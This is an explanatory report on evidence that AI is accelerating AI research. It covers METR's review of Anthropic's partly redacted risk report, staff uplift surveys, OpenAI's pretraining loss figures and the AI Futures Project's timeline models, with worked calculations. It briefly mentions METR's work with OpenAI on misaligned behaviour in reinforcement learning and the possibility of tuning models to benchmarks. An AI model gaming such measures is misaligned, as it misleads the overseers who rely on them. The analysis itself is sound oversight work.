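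In its earlier *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR judged Anthropic's redactions justified on balance. This time METR recorded Anthropic's reason for the redactions without endorsing it, and warned that the public would have to rely on METR's judgement far more than was ideal. Publishing everything would have let outsiders join the argument, but it might not have produced agreement. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

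### How much faster Anthropic is moving

Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, where someone can state the goal clearly and grade the result. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

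Part of the support comes from the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index by the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only the error in each model's score. METR also had to choose which models to include and assume a distribution of task difficulty. Other reasonable choices give estimates from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Brinsa reports that METR thought most of these choices fitted the data about equally well.

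An estimate of acceleration depends on the earlier rate of progress as much as the recent one. When METR included models from every developer, its estimate fell to 1.4 times. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may understate how good its models were, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. As a hypothetical example of the first explanation, if the index rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and by 19 points a year afterwards, progress would appear to have accelerated 1.9 times. If the true earlier rate was 13.5 points a year, the acceleration would be only 1.4 times.

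METR could also have guessed too low. Some growth rates had risen again shortly before the study ended, and the models' real-world effects have sometimes grown faster than the index.

The cause is harder to establish than the pace. METR is confident that growth in training compute did not speed up enough between the two periods to explain the change. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and thinks that other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. In interviews, one researcher said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff had no agreed figure for AI's share.

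### What a reader can check

Index scores for Anthropic's released models alone could also reflect a single jump when Mythos appeared. With the numbers above, a jump of 9 points followed by a return to 10 points a year gives the same total after one year as steady growth of 19 points a year. Only scores from later models can show which happened, because after a single jump those models would improve at the old rate. The most important later models from Anthropic are Models 2, 3 and 4, which the public cannot use.

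METR's graph includes scores for these models, so readers can at least see that the faster trend continued. The scores also raised the estimated acceleration. Anthropic had put it at 1.7 times in the system card for Haiku 5.5, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR reached 1.9 by adding data from newer, unreleased models.

The published evidence supports METR's conclusions to very different degrees:

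| Conclusion | What readers can examine | What they must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Index scores have grown 1.9 times as fast | Plotted scores, the interval and the alternative estimates | Anthropic's tests of models that nobody outside can run |
| Progress on well-specified tasks has about doubled | The index and some of what staff told METR | The redacted evidence, and the weight METR gave it |
| Faster growth in compute is not the cause | METR's stated confidence | METR's reading of Anthropic's internal records |
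| AI causes about 80% of the acceleration | Interviews and polls that point in different directions | METR's guess, which rests partly on redacted evidence |
| No major bottleneck is visible for the next 12 months | Very little | METR's judgement, which changed several times |

The conclusion about bottlenecks is the hardest to check. METR looked for limits on algorithms, data, and compute for training and experiments, and saw no evidence that any of them would stop further progress within a year. TheZvi points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of various bottlenecks. METR said that its understanding of them changed several times as it received more detail, and that it was not confident in the result. Yet this conclusion matters most for what happens next, and it was part of the reason some readers moved their forecasts earlier.

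Readers still have some reason to trust METR, because its team had not expected to find substantial acceleration and so was not simply confirming a prior belief. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic, who had seen the redacted material, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. But he and METR relied on many of the same internal records, so his agreement does little to rule out errors in those records. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, accepts the central finding as significant but notes that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. That assessment seems about right. The public evidence makes some acceleration likely, and METR's word is a good reason to put it near a factor of two, but outsiders have little independent basis for saying how much of it AI caused.

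### What Anthropic's own reports left out

In May 2026, METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion (METR, 2026).

Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its sample size, how it framed the questions and how coarse they were. METR's earlier research had also shown that it is hard to get accurate answers to such questions.

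The report's argument also left out the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it. By November, METR had found roughly this at Anthropic. Staff said that research was advancing mainly because AI assisted people, with only some signs that AI would soon contribute more by itself. A company that watched only for full automation could double its pace of research without noticing an important change.

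Much of the February evidence was private even though Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any particular redaction. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that Anthropic relied heavily on internal research tests, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration and the staff survey, and published only summaries of the survey results. METR did not review whether leaving the rest out was appropriate. A count of redactions can therefore make a document look more open than it is, because a company has nothing to redact if it never includes a test in its report.

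#### The August report

In its public August report, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold but called it significant. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported this the same day. METR also read the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the speed-up might plausibly have passed two already.

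METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97 times. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Both phrases are accurate, but a reader who knows only that the speed-up is significant and below two might reasonably guess 1.4. KSL quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

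METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR disagreed about Anthropic's early-warning threshold and considered it plausible that those models had already crossed it. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom TheZvi quotes, went further in November, saying that the threshold for dramatic acceleration appeared to have been crossed.

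Whether Anthropic has crossed a line set at an AI-driven doubling depends on how one counts. Suppose the company's pace was 1 in the earlier period and is 2 now. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without the extra help would be 1.2, so this help makes research

2 ÷ 1.2 = 1.67 times as fast

By this count, AI has not doubled the pace. But Anthropic's researchers were already using AI in the earlier period. If AI had made them 1.2 times as fast then, its full effect is now

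1.67 × 1.2 = 2.0

The same evidence could put the company below the threshold or exactly on it, depending on how much AI helped in the earlier period, which outsiders don't know. The public can learn little from a threshold like this unless the company also publishes the starting point and how it attributes progress to AI.

### Why staff misjudge their own uplift

Anthropic's employees give much higher figures for uplift than METR does, at four times in the spring and around 12 times in October. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the October figure was for the company's most capable internal model and was double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The October answers were emoji reactions to informal Slack polls. METR treated them as very weak evidence because employees had put little effort into answering and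 because one person's productivity is not the same as a whole company's pace.

METR has good reason to be careful. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* summarises a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025 with 16 experienced software developers. They worked on 246 tasks in projects they had known for an average of five years, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer when they could use AI.

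For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the developers thought they had needed 80 minutes but had needed 119, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff made an error of the same size in the spring, their fourfold uplift would really be about 2.7-fold. But there is no particular reason to expect the same error, since Anthropic's staff have far more experience with AI than the developers in the trial had.

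The trial also can't show whether AI slows developers down now, because its participants mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are several generations old. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, says the group's later work found self-reported uplift of around two times across a wide range of engineers and researchers. METR could not check this with another randomised trial because developers are now too reluctant to work without AI. If those who benefit most refuse to take part, a trial of the remaining developers will probably underestimate the effect. Randomised trials are the best way to correct self-reports, but they have become much harder to run while companies have come to rely more on self-reports.

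People can also misjudge uplift even when they time themselves correctly, because AI changes which tasks they choose. Suppose a researcher spends seven hours on her usual work without AI, and one hour having an AI build a dashboard that would have taken her 20 hours by hand. Her eight hours of work would have taken 27 hours without AI, an apparent uplift of 3.4 times. But she would never have spent 20 hours on the dashboard. If it is worth only as much as one hour of her usual work, she has gained nothing. Kwa's colleagues at METR have used AI to build a web interface for long agent runs, and to redo a project's entire statistical method for a single check.

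Some outside estimates are much lower than the employees'. Early in 2026, just before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Redwood Research estimated the speed-up in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6 times, up from 1.4 at the start of the year. This estimate was also a judgement, and it did not account for the new model.

### From more code to faster research

Companies can also publish figures on their staff's output. Anthropic reported that each contributor merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as from 2021 to 2024. It gave Claude's share of the code as over 80% in June, but by August described it only as a "large majority".

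These figures don't show whether people now write more or less code than they did before AI. If Claude wrote exactly 80% of eight times as much code, people wrote the other 20%, which is 1.6 times as much as before. If Claude wrote 95%, which also fits "over 80%", people wrote only 0.4 times as much. The figures also don't show how useful the extra code is.

Kwa tried to work out what the eightfold increase means for research. He divided a researcher's work into coding and everything else, and assumed that

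research output = (amount of code)^β × (everything else)^(1−β)

where β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before they had AI. If they spent half their time on it, and AI helps with nothing else, eight times as much code makes a researcher

8^0.5 = 2.83 times as productive

Research also needs computing power for experiments, which AI help does not supply. Kwa takes a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in which the speed of research is roughly

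(researcher productivity)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45

With computing power unchanged, researchers who are 2.83 times as productive speed up research by 2.83^0.55, or 1.77 times. An eightfold rise in code has become less than a doubling. Putting other estimates through the same formula gives a wide range of results:

| Starting estimate | Researcher productivity | Speed of research |
|---|---|---|
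| Redwood's estimate from early 2026 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Eight times the code, but AI uses 1.83 times as many lines for the same job | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Eight times the code | 2.83 | 1.77 |
| Eight times the code, and other work goes 1.3 times as fast | 3.22 | 1.9 |
| Anthropic staff's estimate from the spring | 4 | 2.1 |
| Anthropic staff's estimate from October | 12 | 3.9 |

The top row is generous, because Redwood's figure covers engineering and not the rest of a researcher's job.

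Taken literally, the staff's spring estimate means that AI had already more than doubled the pace of research. But in April, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Mythos Preview that the speed-up from AI fell well short of a sustained doubling. Either the staff were too optimistic or their productivity matters less to the company's pace than Greenblatt assumes in the formula. The October estimate has the same problem, since 3.9 is above even the high figure that METR said would not surprise it.

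The formula can also be used to estimate productivity from pace. If AI actually multiplies the pace by 1.67 to 2, the two answers from the threshold example, researchers are 2.5 to 3.5 times as productive as they would be without it. Kwa's central estimate in July was about 2.5. By this estimate, AI helps Anthropic's researchers a great deal, but several times less than they report.

#### How far to trust the calculation

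The first step is sturdier than it looks. Kwa's simple equation assumes that more code can make up for less of other work to a moderate degree. If code could hardly replace other work at all, researchers would spend less time coding, and AI would have to make them very fast at it to produce eight times as much. If code could easily replace other work, they would spend nearly all their time on it, and a smaller speed-up would be enough. The resulting productivity is similar in each case:

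| How easily code replaces other work | Coding speed-up per hour | Share of time spent coding | Researcher productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| Moderately | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| Very easily | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

This agreement is a mathematical coincidence that occurs when output rises about eightfold. Anthropic could help outsiders tell these cases apart by publishing the share of time its researchers now spend coding, which would reveal little about how the company trains its models.

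Other assumptions matter more. The share of time researchers spent coding before AI is a guess based on asking people. If it was 30%, eight times as much code would make researchers only 1.9 times as productive. The table's figure of 1.83 for the extra length of AI's code is also uncertain, because it comes from just 10 developers in METR's 2025 trial and has a confidence interval from 1.22 to 2.57. Kwa thinks newer models cannot have made Anthropic's code much wordier, because AI was already writing most of it when output was 2.5 times the old level, and output has more than tripled since then.

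He is less sure about code that barely matters. When Kwa posted the analysis on a forum, one commenter said AI let their team test product ideas faster and more cheaply, but they found good ideas about as often as before. A research team in that position could produce eight times as much code and learn little more.

The conclusions are Kwa's, and others at METR disagree with his assumptions. He had Claude check the mathematics, but no other person did. His calculation still shows that outsiders can use one published number to rule out the idea that eight times as much code means eight times as much research, and to see which missing facts would change the answer. Outsiders could not calculate anything from Anthropic's August statement that its research was going less than twice as fast.

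### OpenAI's loss figures

OpenAI published its pretraining losses in November, so outsiders could analyse them without visiting the company. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR calculated that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which describe how models improve with more computing power and data, would suggest a slowdown.

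Readers can roughly check how fast the loss has fallen. GPT-3.5, from late 2022, had a loss of 0.99. TheZvi notes that GPT-4, at 0.91, differed little from GPT-5.2 almost three years later. If GPT-5.2 was also at 0.91, the loss fell by 0.08 in about three years, or 0.027 a year. HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開* reports that Microsoft's figure of 0.819 was close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in late June 2026. On the same assumption, the loss then fell from 0.91 to about 0.82 in half a year, or 0.18 a year, a little under seven times the earlier rate.

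The result is sensitive to small errors. If GPT-5.2's loss was 0.89, the earlier fall was faster and the later one slower, and the ratio drops to about four. But OpenAI published a graph with a point for each model, so readers can see and dispute the values, which they cannot do with the evidence Anthropic removed from METR's assessment. Daniel Kokotajlo thanked OpenAI for the figures and said it had shared more than Anthropic had.

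OpenAI's disclosure is limited too. It acknowledges that its test set, drawn from internal code, is small. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of the measurement. One possible cause is that OpenAI changed how its models split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which would affect the loss per token. TheZvi doubts that this explains the curve but does not rule it out. Microsoft showed that another company can use the test, but it did not test OpenAI's models.

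#### What the loss leaves out

Loss can fall seven times faster without AI improving seven times faster. From 2023 to late 2025, OpenAI's loss barely moved, but its models improved a great deal because, after pretraining, the company taught them to reason. Anyone who saw only the loss in 2025 would have thought OpenAI had stalled.

Jared Kaplan's main objection, that the measure misses what a model learns after pretraining, therefore applies to the past as well as to a future speed limit. His warning that developers could manipulate the measure also matters for outsiders. If OpenAI trained its next model on more code like the code in the test, the loss would fall even if the model were no better at anything else. Anthropic's index scores finished models, so it includes the effects of training after pretraining, but a developer can tune a model to benchmarks too. The 1.9 for Anthropic and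 the 7 for OpenAI measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show which company is accelerating more.

Pachocki thinks new transformative abilities will appear when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, but Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI does not know what they will be and may not be testing for them. An outsider could extend the loss curve to guess when a model will reach that range, but could not use it to predict what the model will be able to do.

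The curve also cannot show why progress sped up. OpenAI attributes the steep fall in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and only partly to automation. METR thinks AI caused most of the acceleration at Anthropic. Both could be right, since the companies may have sped up for different reasons, and a single large training run can lower the loss without any help from AI. To find out, someone would need to study OpenAI's compute records and interview its researchers, as METR did at Anthropic. METR's current agreement with OpenAI covers misaligned behaviour in reinforcement learning, not the causes of the acceleration.

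## Why forecasters publish their model assumptions

Forecasters outside the companies have to predict dates from partial evidence like this. They have few trade secrets to protect, and much of their input is guesswork. The AI Futures Project therefore publishes its whole model, with a website where anyone can change the guesses and get a new date.

### Reasoning transparency

*Reasoning transparency* means stating a conclusion along with the evidence and judgements behind it and how confident one is in it, so that others can check it. The best-known account is Luke Muehlhauser's (2017) guidance for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving.

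Muehlhauser starts from the premise that readers of any analysis want to know how much it should change their minds. To judge that, they need to know how the writer did the research, what shortcuts the writer took, and how confident the writer is in each claim. Scientific papers often describe their methods carefully but include little about their authors' confidence, or they cite an entire book to support one point.

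Muehlhauser's three main recommendations are that writers open with a summary that links to the fuller arguments, show which considerations matter most to the conclusion, and state how confident they are in each major claim and what supports it. The support might be a careful reading of several studies, a quick skim of one, an expert's opinion or a hunch, and readers should know which. In a report on insomnia, for example, he guessed that a better way of measuring sleep would cost between $2 million and $20 million to develop. He added that the numbers came from vague memories of conversations and could be wrong by a factor of ten, so readers know not to rely on them.

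Muehlhauser doesn't ask writers to document everything. The charity evaluator GiveWell supported its review of one malaria charity with 125 endnotes, and he thinks most analyses don't deserve that much effort. When writers can't share their reasons for a view, Muehlhauser recommends that they say so.

A short forecast can meet this standard without equations. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a METR forecaster explains a guess about the longest 50% time horizon at the end of 2026. The best model's horizon was about five hours, and horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours. Recent progress might have been faster than the long-run trend, so the forecaster raised the guess to 24 hours. Anyone who thinks the recent speed-up was noise can remove that adjustment. Anthropic published no such steps for its prediction of powerful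 AI by early 2027, so Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had to work out his own before he could test it.

### What the AI Futures Project hopes to gain

A forecast of when AI will automate its own development depends on dozens of considerations, and the AI Futures Project thinks people are bad at combining that many in their heads. To write the forecast as equations, the forecaster has to state how much each consideration counts. Readers can then see which trends and arguments led to the date, and they can change a guess they disagree with without rejecting the rest. The group can also add new data as it arrives.

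Writing assumptions down also helps people find mistakes. After the group published its earlier model with *AI 2027* in April 2025, a blogger known as titotal criticized the model in detail. While building a replacement, the group found that the old equations treated improvements in AI software as if they never became harder to find. The old model also had a bug that exaggerated how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding.

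With Eli Lifland's median settings, the new model moved the predicted arrival of a superhuman coder, a milestone slightly stronger than Automated Coder, from January 2027 to December 2031. Because the group used an explicit model, it could trace the five-year shift to specific changes, which a forecaster working from intuition could not have done. About two years came from giving AI a smaller effect on research in the early stages, and about one each from revised estimates of other inputs, slower growth in computing power and staff, and the need for computing power to run experiments.

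Other researchers can also build on a published model. For METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa reduced the AI Futures Model's 33 parameters to eight because he found the original very complex. He could do this only because the model's equations were public, but the complexity he found shows that a published model can still be hard to understand.

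### How the December 2025 model works

The AI Futures Model has three stages. The first dates the arrival of an Automated Coder. The group extends METR's time horizons until they reach a length at which, in its judgement, AI could replace a company's programmers. It then works out how much *effective compute* an AI would need to get there:

effective compute = training compute × software efficiency

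If a company trains a model with three times as much computing power and methods that are twice as efficient, effective compute rises sixfold. Using effective compute instead of calendar time lets the group account for events that would change the pace of progress. A chip shortage would delay the Automated Coder, and AI help with research would bring it forward.

The group's model assumes that the share of coding tasks AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. The group sets the top of the curve at 105%, because a curve that only approached 100% would always leave some tasks to people, which the group considers unrealistic. Kwa calls the exact figure somewhat arbitrary.

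The second stage is about *research taste*, meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. Automated coding lets a company set up experiments faster, but the company still has a limited supply of computing power to run them on. It then gains more from choosing better experiments:

research effort = research taste × rate of experiments

In Lifland's December settings, a one-in-a-thousand researcher gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as a typical one. AI gradually replaces the researchers whose taste it surpasses, so the company's average taste rises slowly at first and then quickly. This stage ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher, which can replace all the company's human AI researchers.

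The third stage is a feedback loop. AI does research that makes software more efficient, which produces better AI, which does better research. Ideas also become harder to find:

growth rate of software efficiency = research effort ÷ (software efficiency)^β

A higher β means that ideas get harder to find more quickly. Suppose β is 0.5 and software becomes four times as efficient. The company then needs twice the research effort to keep improving its software at the same rate, since 4^0.5 = 2. If the better software makes AI researchers more than twice as effective, progress speeds up. If it makes them less than twice as effective, progress slows unless something else makes up the difference.

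With Lifland's median settings, if only AI's research taste improved, each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed would take 20% longer than the last. But in 38% of the simulations, each doubling takes less time than the last. The full model also includes growth in computing power, so AI can still advance quickly when better taste alone would not make the doublings speed up.

Only some of the inputs rest on measurements, and the group calls the others intuitive guesses:

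| Input | Basis |
|---|---|
| Today's time horizon | METR's tests |
| How fast the horizon doubles | METR's tests, plus a judgement about which period to use |
| The horizon an Automated Coder needs | A guess |
| Whether each doubling comes faster than the last | A theoretical argument, and a guess about the size of the effect |
| Future computing power and staff | Projections that growth will slow |
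| How fast AI's research taste improves | How quickly AI has passed through the human range in other skills |

The inputs in the first stage therefore have more evidence behind them than those in the later stages. Daniel Kokotajlo doesn't trust the model very much on when coding will be automated, and he trusts it even less on how fast AI will advance after that.

### A worked example without feedback

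A reader can reproduce the core of the first stage with a calculator by leaving out AI's effect on research and any change in the growth of computing power. The starting point is the 80% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) puts it at 1 hour 16 minutes after correcting for errors in estimated task lengths. That is 9% above the standard estimate, which is therefore about 1 hour 10 minutes, or 1.17 hours.

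Suppose an Automated Coder needs an 80% horizon of three years. At 2,000 working hours a year, this is 6,000 hours. The number of doublings from here to there is

log₂(6,000 ÷ 1.17) = 12.3

If each doubling takes 5.5 months, the wait is 12.3 × 5.5, or about 68 months. If a one-year horizon is enough and each doubling takes 4 months, the wait is

log₂(2,000 ÷ 1.17) × 4 = 10.7 × 4 = 43 months

These are the two assumptions that Kokotajlo changed in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which came out in April. Counting from February 2026, they have these effects separately and together:

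| | Three-year horizon needed | One-year horizon needed |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 5.5 months | 68 months (October 2031) | 59 months (January 2031) |
| Doubling every 4 months | 49 months (March 2030) | 43 months (September 2029) |

The doubling time affects the forecast date more than the required time horizon does. Changing the doubling time brings the date forward by 16 to 19 months, while cutting the required horizon by two thirds brings it forward by only six to nine. Kokotajlo has asked whether a one-month horizon would be enough for an Automated Coder or whether it would need 100 years. With a 4-month doubling time, a one-month horizon would arrive after 29 months and a 100-year horizon after 70, a gap of less than three and a half years even though the second horizon is 1,200 times as long.

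An error in the starting horizon matters even less. METR found that other reasonable ways of fitting its data could raise a recent model's 80% horizon by up to 100%. Doubling the starting horizon would move the forecast date earlier by one doubling time, which is 4 months in the faster case.

#### Where the doubling time comes from

METR's data support Kokotajlo's change of doubling time, though partly because METR changed its tests. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks. 50% horizons had doubled every 165 days (about 5.4 months) since 2023 on the old tasks, and every 131 days (4.3 months) on the new ones. For the same AI models, METR's estimates fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5, which made the trend between them steeper.

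METR considers the new tasks an improvement, so this is a good reason to revise the forecast. But the 95% confidence interval for the new doubling time runs from 107 to 161 days. In the example with a one-year requirement, the wait would then be between 38 and 57 months. The estimate also depends on the period chosen, since METR found a doubling time of 89 days when it used data from 2024 onwards. These figures are for 50% horizons, and using them in the example assumes that 80% horizons grow at the same rate. METR finds that the two trends are very similar.

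The other change had less evidence behind it. Kokotajlo cut the time horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one because Opus 4.6 impressed him, and no test measures what horizon is needed. Readers can accept the new doubling time but keep the old requirement, which gives 49 months instead of 43.

#### Doublings that get shorter

The simple calculation gives September 2029 for an Automated Coder, later than Kokotajlo's own median, which in April was mid-2028. His date is earlier partly because he expects AI to speed up research, and partly because he expects *superexponential* growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. He argues that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of any length. The time horizon would then be infinite, which it could never become by doubling at a steady pace.

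Suppose the first doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. The time for n doublings is then

4 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1

A one-year horizon would arrive after about 27 months, in May 2028, and a 100-year horizon only about seven months later. However long the required horizon, it would arrive within 40 months.

People disagree strongly about whether growth will be faster than exponential, and the answer greatly affects the forecast. Kwa found that the parameter controlling this could move the arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. When Kokotajlo switched to ordinary exponential growth in December and kept his other settings, his median date moved five years later, to 2034. A reader who saw only his median would not know how much it depended on this one theoretical argument.

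### The model's output and the forecaster's own view

Lifland and Kokotajlo publish both the dates the model produces from their settings and the dates they reach after adjusting for whatever they think the equations leave out.

In December, the model gave a median of late 2030 for an Automated Coder under Lifland's settings, but his own forecast was mid-2032. He expected the model to contain undiscovered mistakes. When using the group's earlier model, he had moved a date from December 2028 to 2030 for the same reason, and he now thought the later date looked more accurate. He also worried that companies might run short of training data, which the equations do not treat separately.

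He adjusted the forecast for what happens after an Automated Coder in the opposite direction, raising the chance of superintelligence within three years of that milestone from the model's 43% to 60%. The model doesn't cover the possibility that AI might also automate chip design and production and much of the wider economy.

Kokotajlo intuitively expected an earlier date than the model gave. He decided his intuition was probably wrong, largely followed the model, and then added a year for caution, which moved his median from 2029 to 2030. (The April update gives his earlier median as late 2029.) He also mentioned private information that pointed to somewhat earlier dates.

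Readers cannot enter that private information on the website. The August version has a similar gap because Kokotajlo drew partly on Greenblatt's private estimate that AI had made labour in AI research 1.7 times as productive. Kokotajlo followed Muehlhauser's advice for such cases by saying that the evidence existed. But even when forecasters are open about their reasoning, outsiders cannot check the parts that rely on what companies or colleagues shared privately.

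Publishing both the model's date and the final date lets readers see how much the forecaster adjusted the result. If Lifland had given only mid-2032, readers could not have known that it included more than a year's margin for unknown errors. With both dates, someone who trusts the equations more than he does can remove that margin. Publishing both also makes it harder for forecasters to keep the date they already believed, because they have to give a reason for departing from the model. They can still do so, since "unknown mistakes" can justify an adjustment of almost any size.

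### The August 2026 version

By the summer, the time horizon was becoming harder to use. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned since May that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes even the enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated, meaning the best models can do almost all of it. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take at least eight hours and estimated the times for the rest. An Automated Coder's horizon might be hundreds of times longer than anything METR could measure.

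*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) therefore added two other ways to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive. One extends the trend in coding uplift, and the other the trend in AI companies' revenue. Each forecaster gives the three methods different weights, and the model combines them. All three forecasters give the most weight to uplift.

#### Extending uplift

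An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the group tracks uplift minus 1, the part that AI adds. It assumes that this quantity doubles at a steady rate until it is large enough for an Automated Coder. The simplest version needs only three numbers. Kokotajlo's medians were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 at the milestone:

log₂((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) × 5 = 4.25 × 5 = 21 months

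Counting from August 2026, this gives May 2028. His date from the full model was about five months earlier, because the doublings in that model speed up as AI takes over the last coding tasks.

People can say more clearly what the threshold should be for uplift than for time horizon. An Automated Coder is by definition an AI that would do a company's coding without its human engineers, which implies a large uplift. The full model puts the uplift at 32 with median settings, and Kokotajlo lowered it to 20 because AI can do a job less efficiently than people and still do it. Using 32 instead of 20 adds less than four months to the forecast.

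The weakness is that nobody knows today's uplift very well. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible figure, from a METR study that probably understated the benefit, while Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in April. Keeping his other two numbers fixed, these estimates give very different dates:

| Present uplift | Months to an Automated Coder | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 44 | spring 2030 |
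| 2 | 21 | May 2028 |
| 4 | 13 | September 2027 |

The doubling time also comes partly from staff surveys. Anthropic's employees reported an uplift of 1.25x with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and, seven months later, 4x with Mythos Preview. The gain from AI (the uplift minus 1) rose twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The group lengthened this to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was well above Anthropic's long-term trend, and Kokotajlo used 5 months out of respect for colleagues who expected slower growth.

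He argues that exaggeration by staff matters little here unless it has grown. If employees always report twice the true gain, the real increase is from 0.125 to 1.5, which is still twelvefold. That is correct, but the first figure was a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and the second was a geometric mean from a later survey. Some of the apparent growth may come from comparing different people and different kinds of average. The group disclosed the difference in a footnote, so readers can discount the trend.

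#### Extending revenue

For the revenue method, the group uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, a benchmark index that Anthropic adapted for its AECI. The leading AI developer's annualised revenue has risen tenfold for every 15-point rise in the index, and in August the index was rising by about 15 points a year. The group extends this relationship until revenue reaches the level it expects of a company that has just built an Automated Coder.

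It expects revenue to grow more slowly than before, by a factor of five to seven a year. A hypothetical twentyfold rise would take about 20 months at sixfold annual growth and 16 months at tenfold. Revenue is easier to observe than uplift, but it also depends on prices, profit margins and how much computing power a company reserves for customers. The revenue level that corresponds to an Automated Coder is another guess.

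#### Three methods and three forecasters

Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date, and this made him slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the same people chose the inputs for every method. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its forecasters might have steered the results towards their existing views without noticing. They tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, though Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's output before he set his uplift numbers.

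The forecasters still disagree with each other. Their final dates for an Automated Coder were:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The two forecasts' 10% dates are only five months apart, but their 90% dates are 40 years apart, so they differ mostly on how likely a long delay is. Halstead thought the model was too confident and cut its 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%. In the comments on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, a reader noted that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts had not moved closer together over time and asked which events would settle the disagreement. Nobody who replied named any, though one of the forecasters admitted that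 the persistent gap was worrying.

While preparing the update, the group also realized it had never been clear whether it was forecasting what would happen or what would happen if nobody deliberately slowed AI down. Its documentation implied the first, but some of its forecasters had been assuming the second. All three now forecast what would happen without a deliberate slowdown, so a law that delayed AI would not by itself mean their dates were wrong.

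The group also changed the equations. It had assumed that AI contributed nothing to the current pace of research, which would have made the forecast date for the Automated Coder too early. It also added the time a company needs to train a new model before it can benefit from better methods, which makes the later stages slower. Implementing and documenting the changes was one reason the update came out late. The group revised its forecasts again on 10 November.

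### What other forecasters publish

Earlier forecasters also published their calculations, but they used a different method to estimate what AI would need. In her 2020 *biological anchors* report, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing power it would take to train something comparable to the human brain, then projected when such a training run would become affordable as methods improved. Her median date for AI with an impact at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's was 2050. A reader could replace her estimate for the brain or her rate of improvement, but the calculation did not include AI speeding up its own development.

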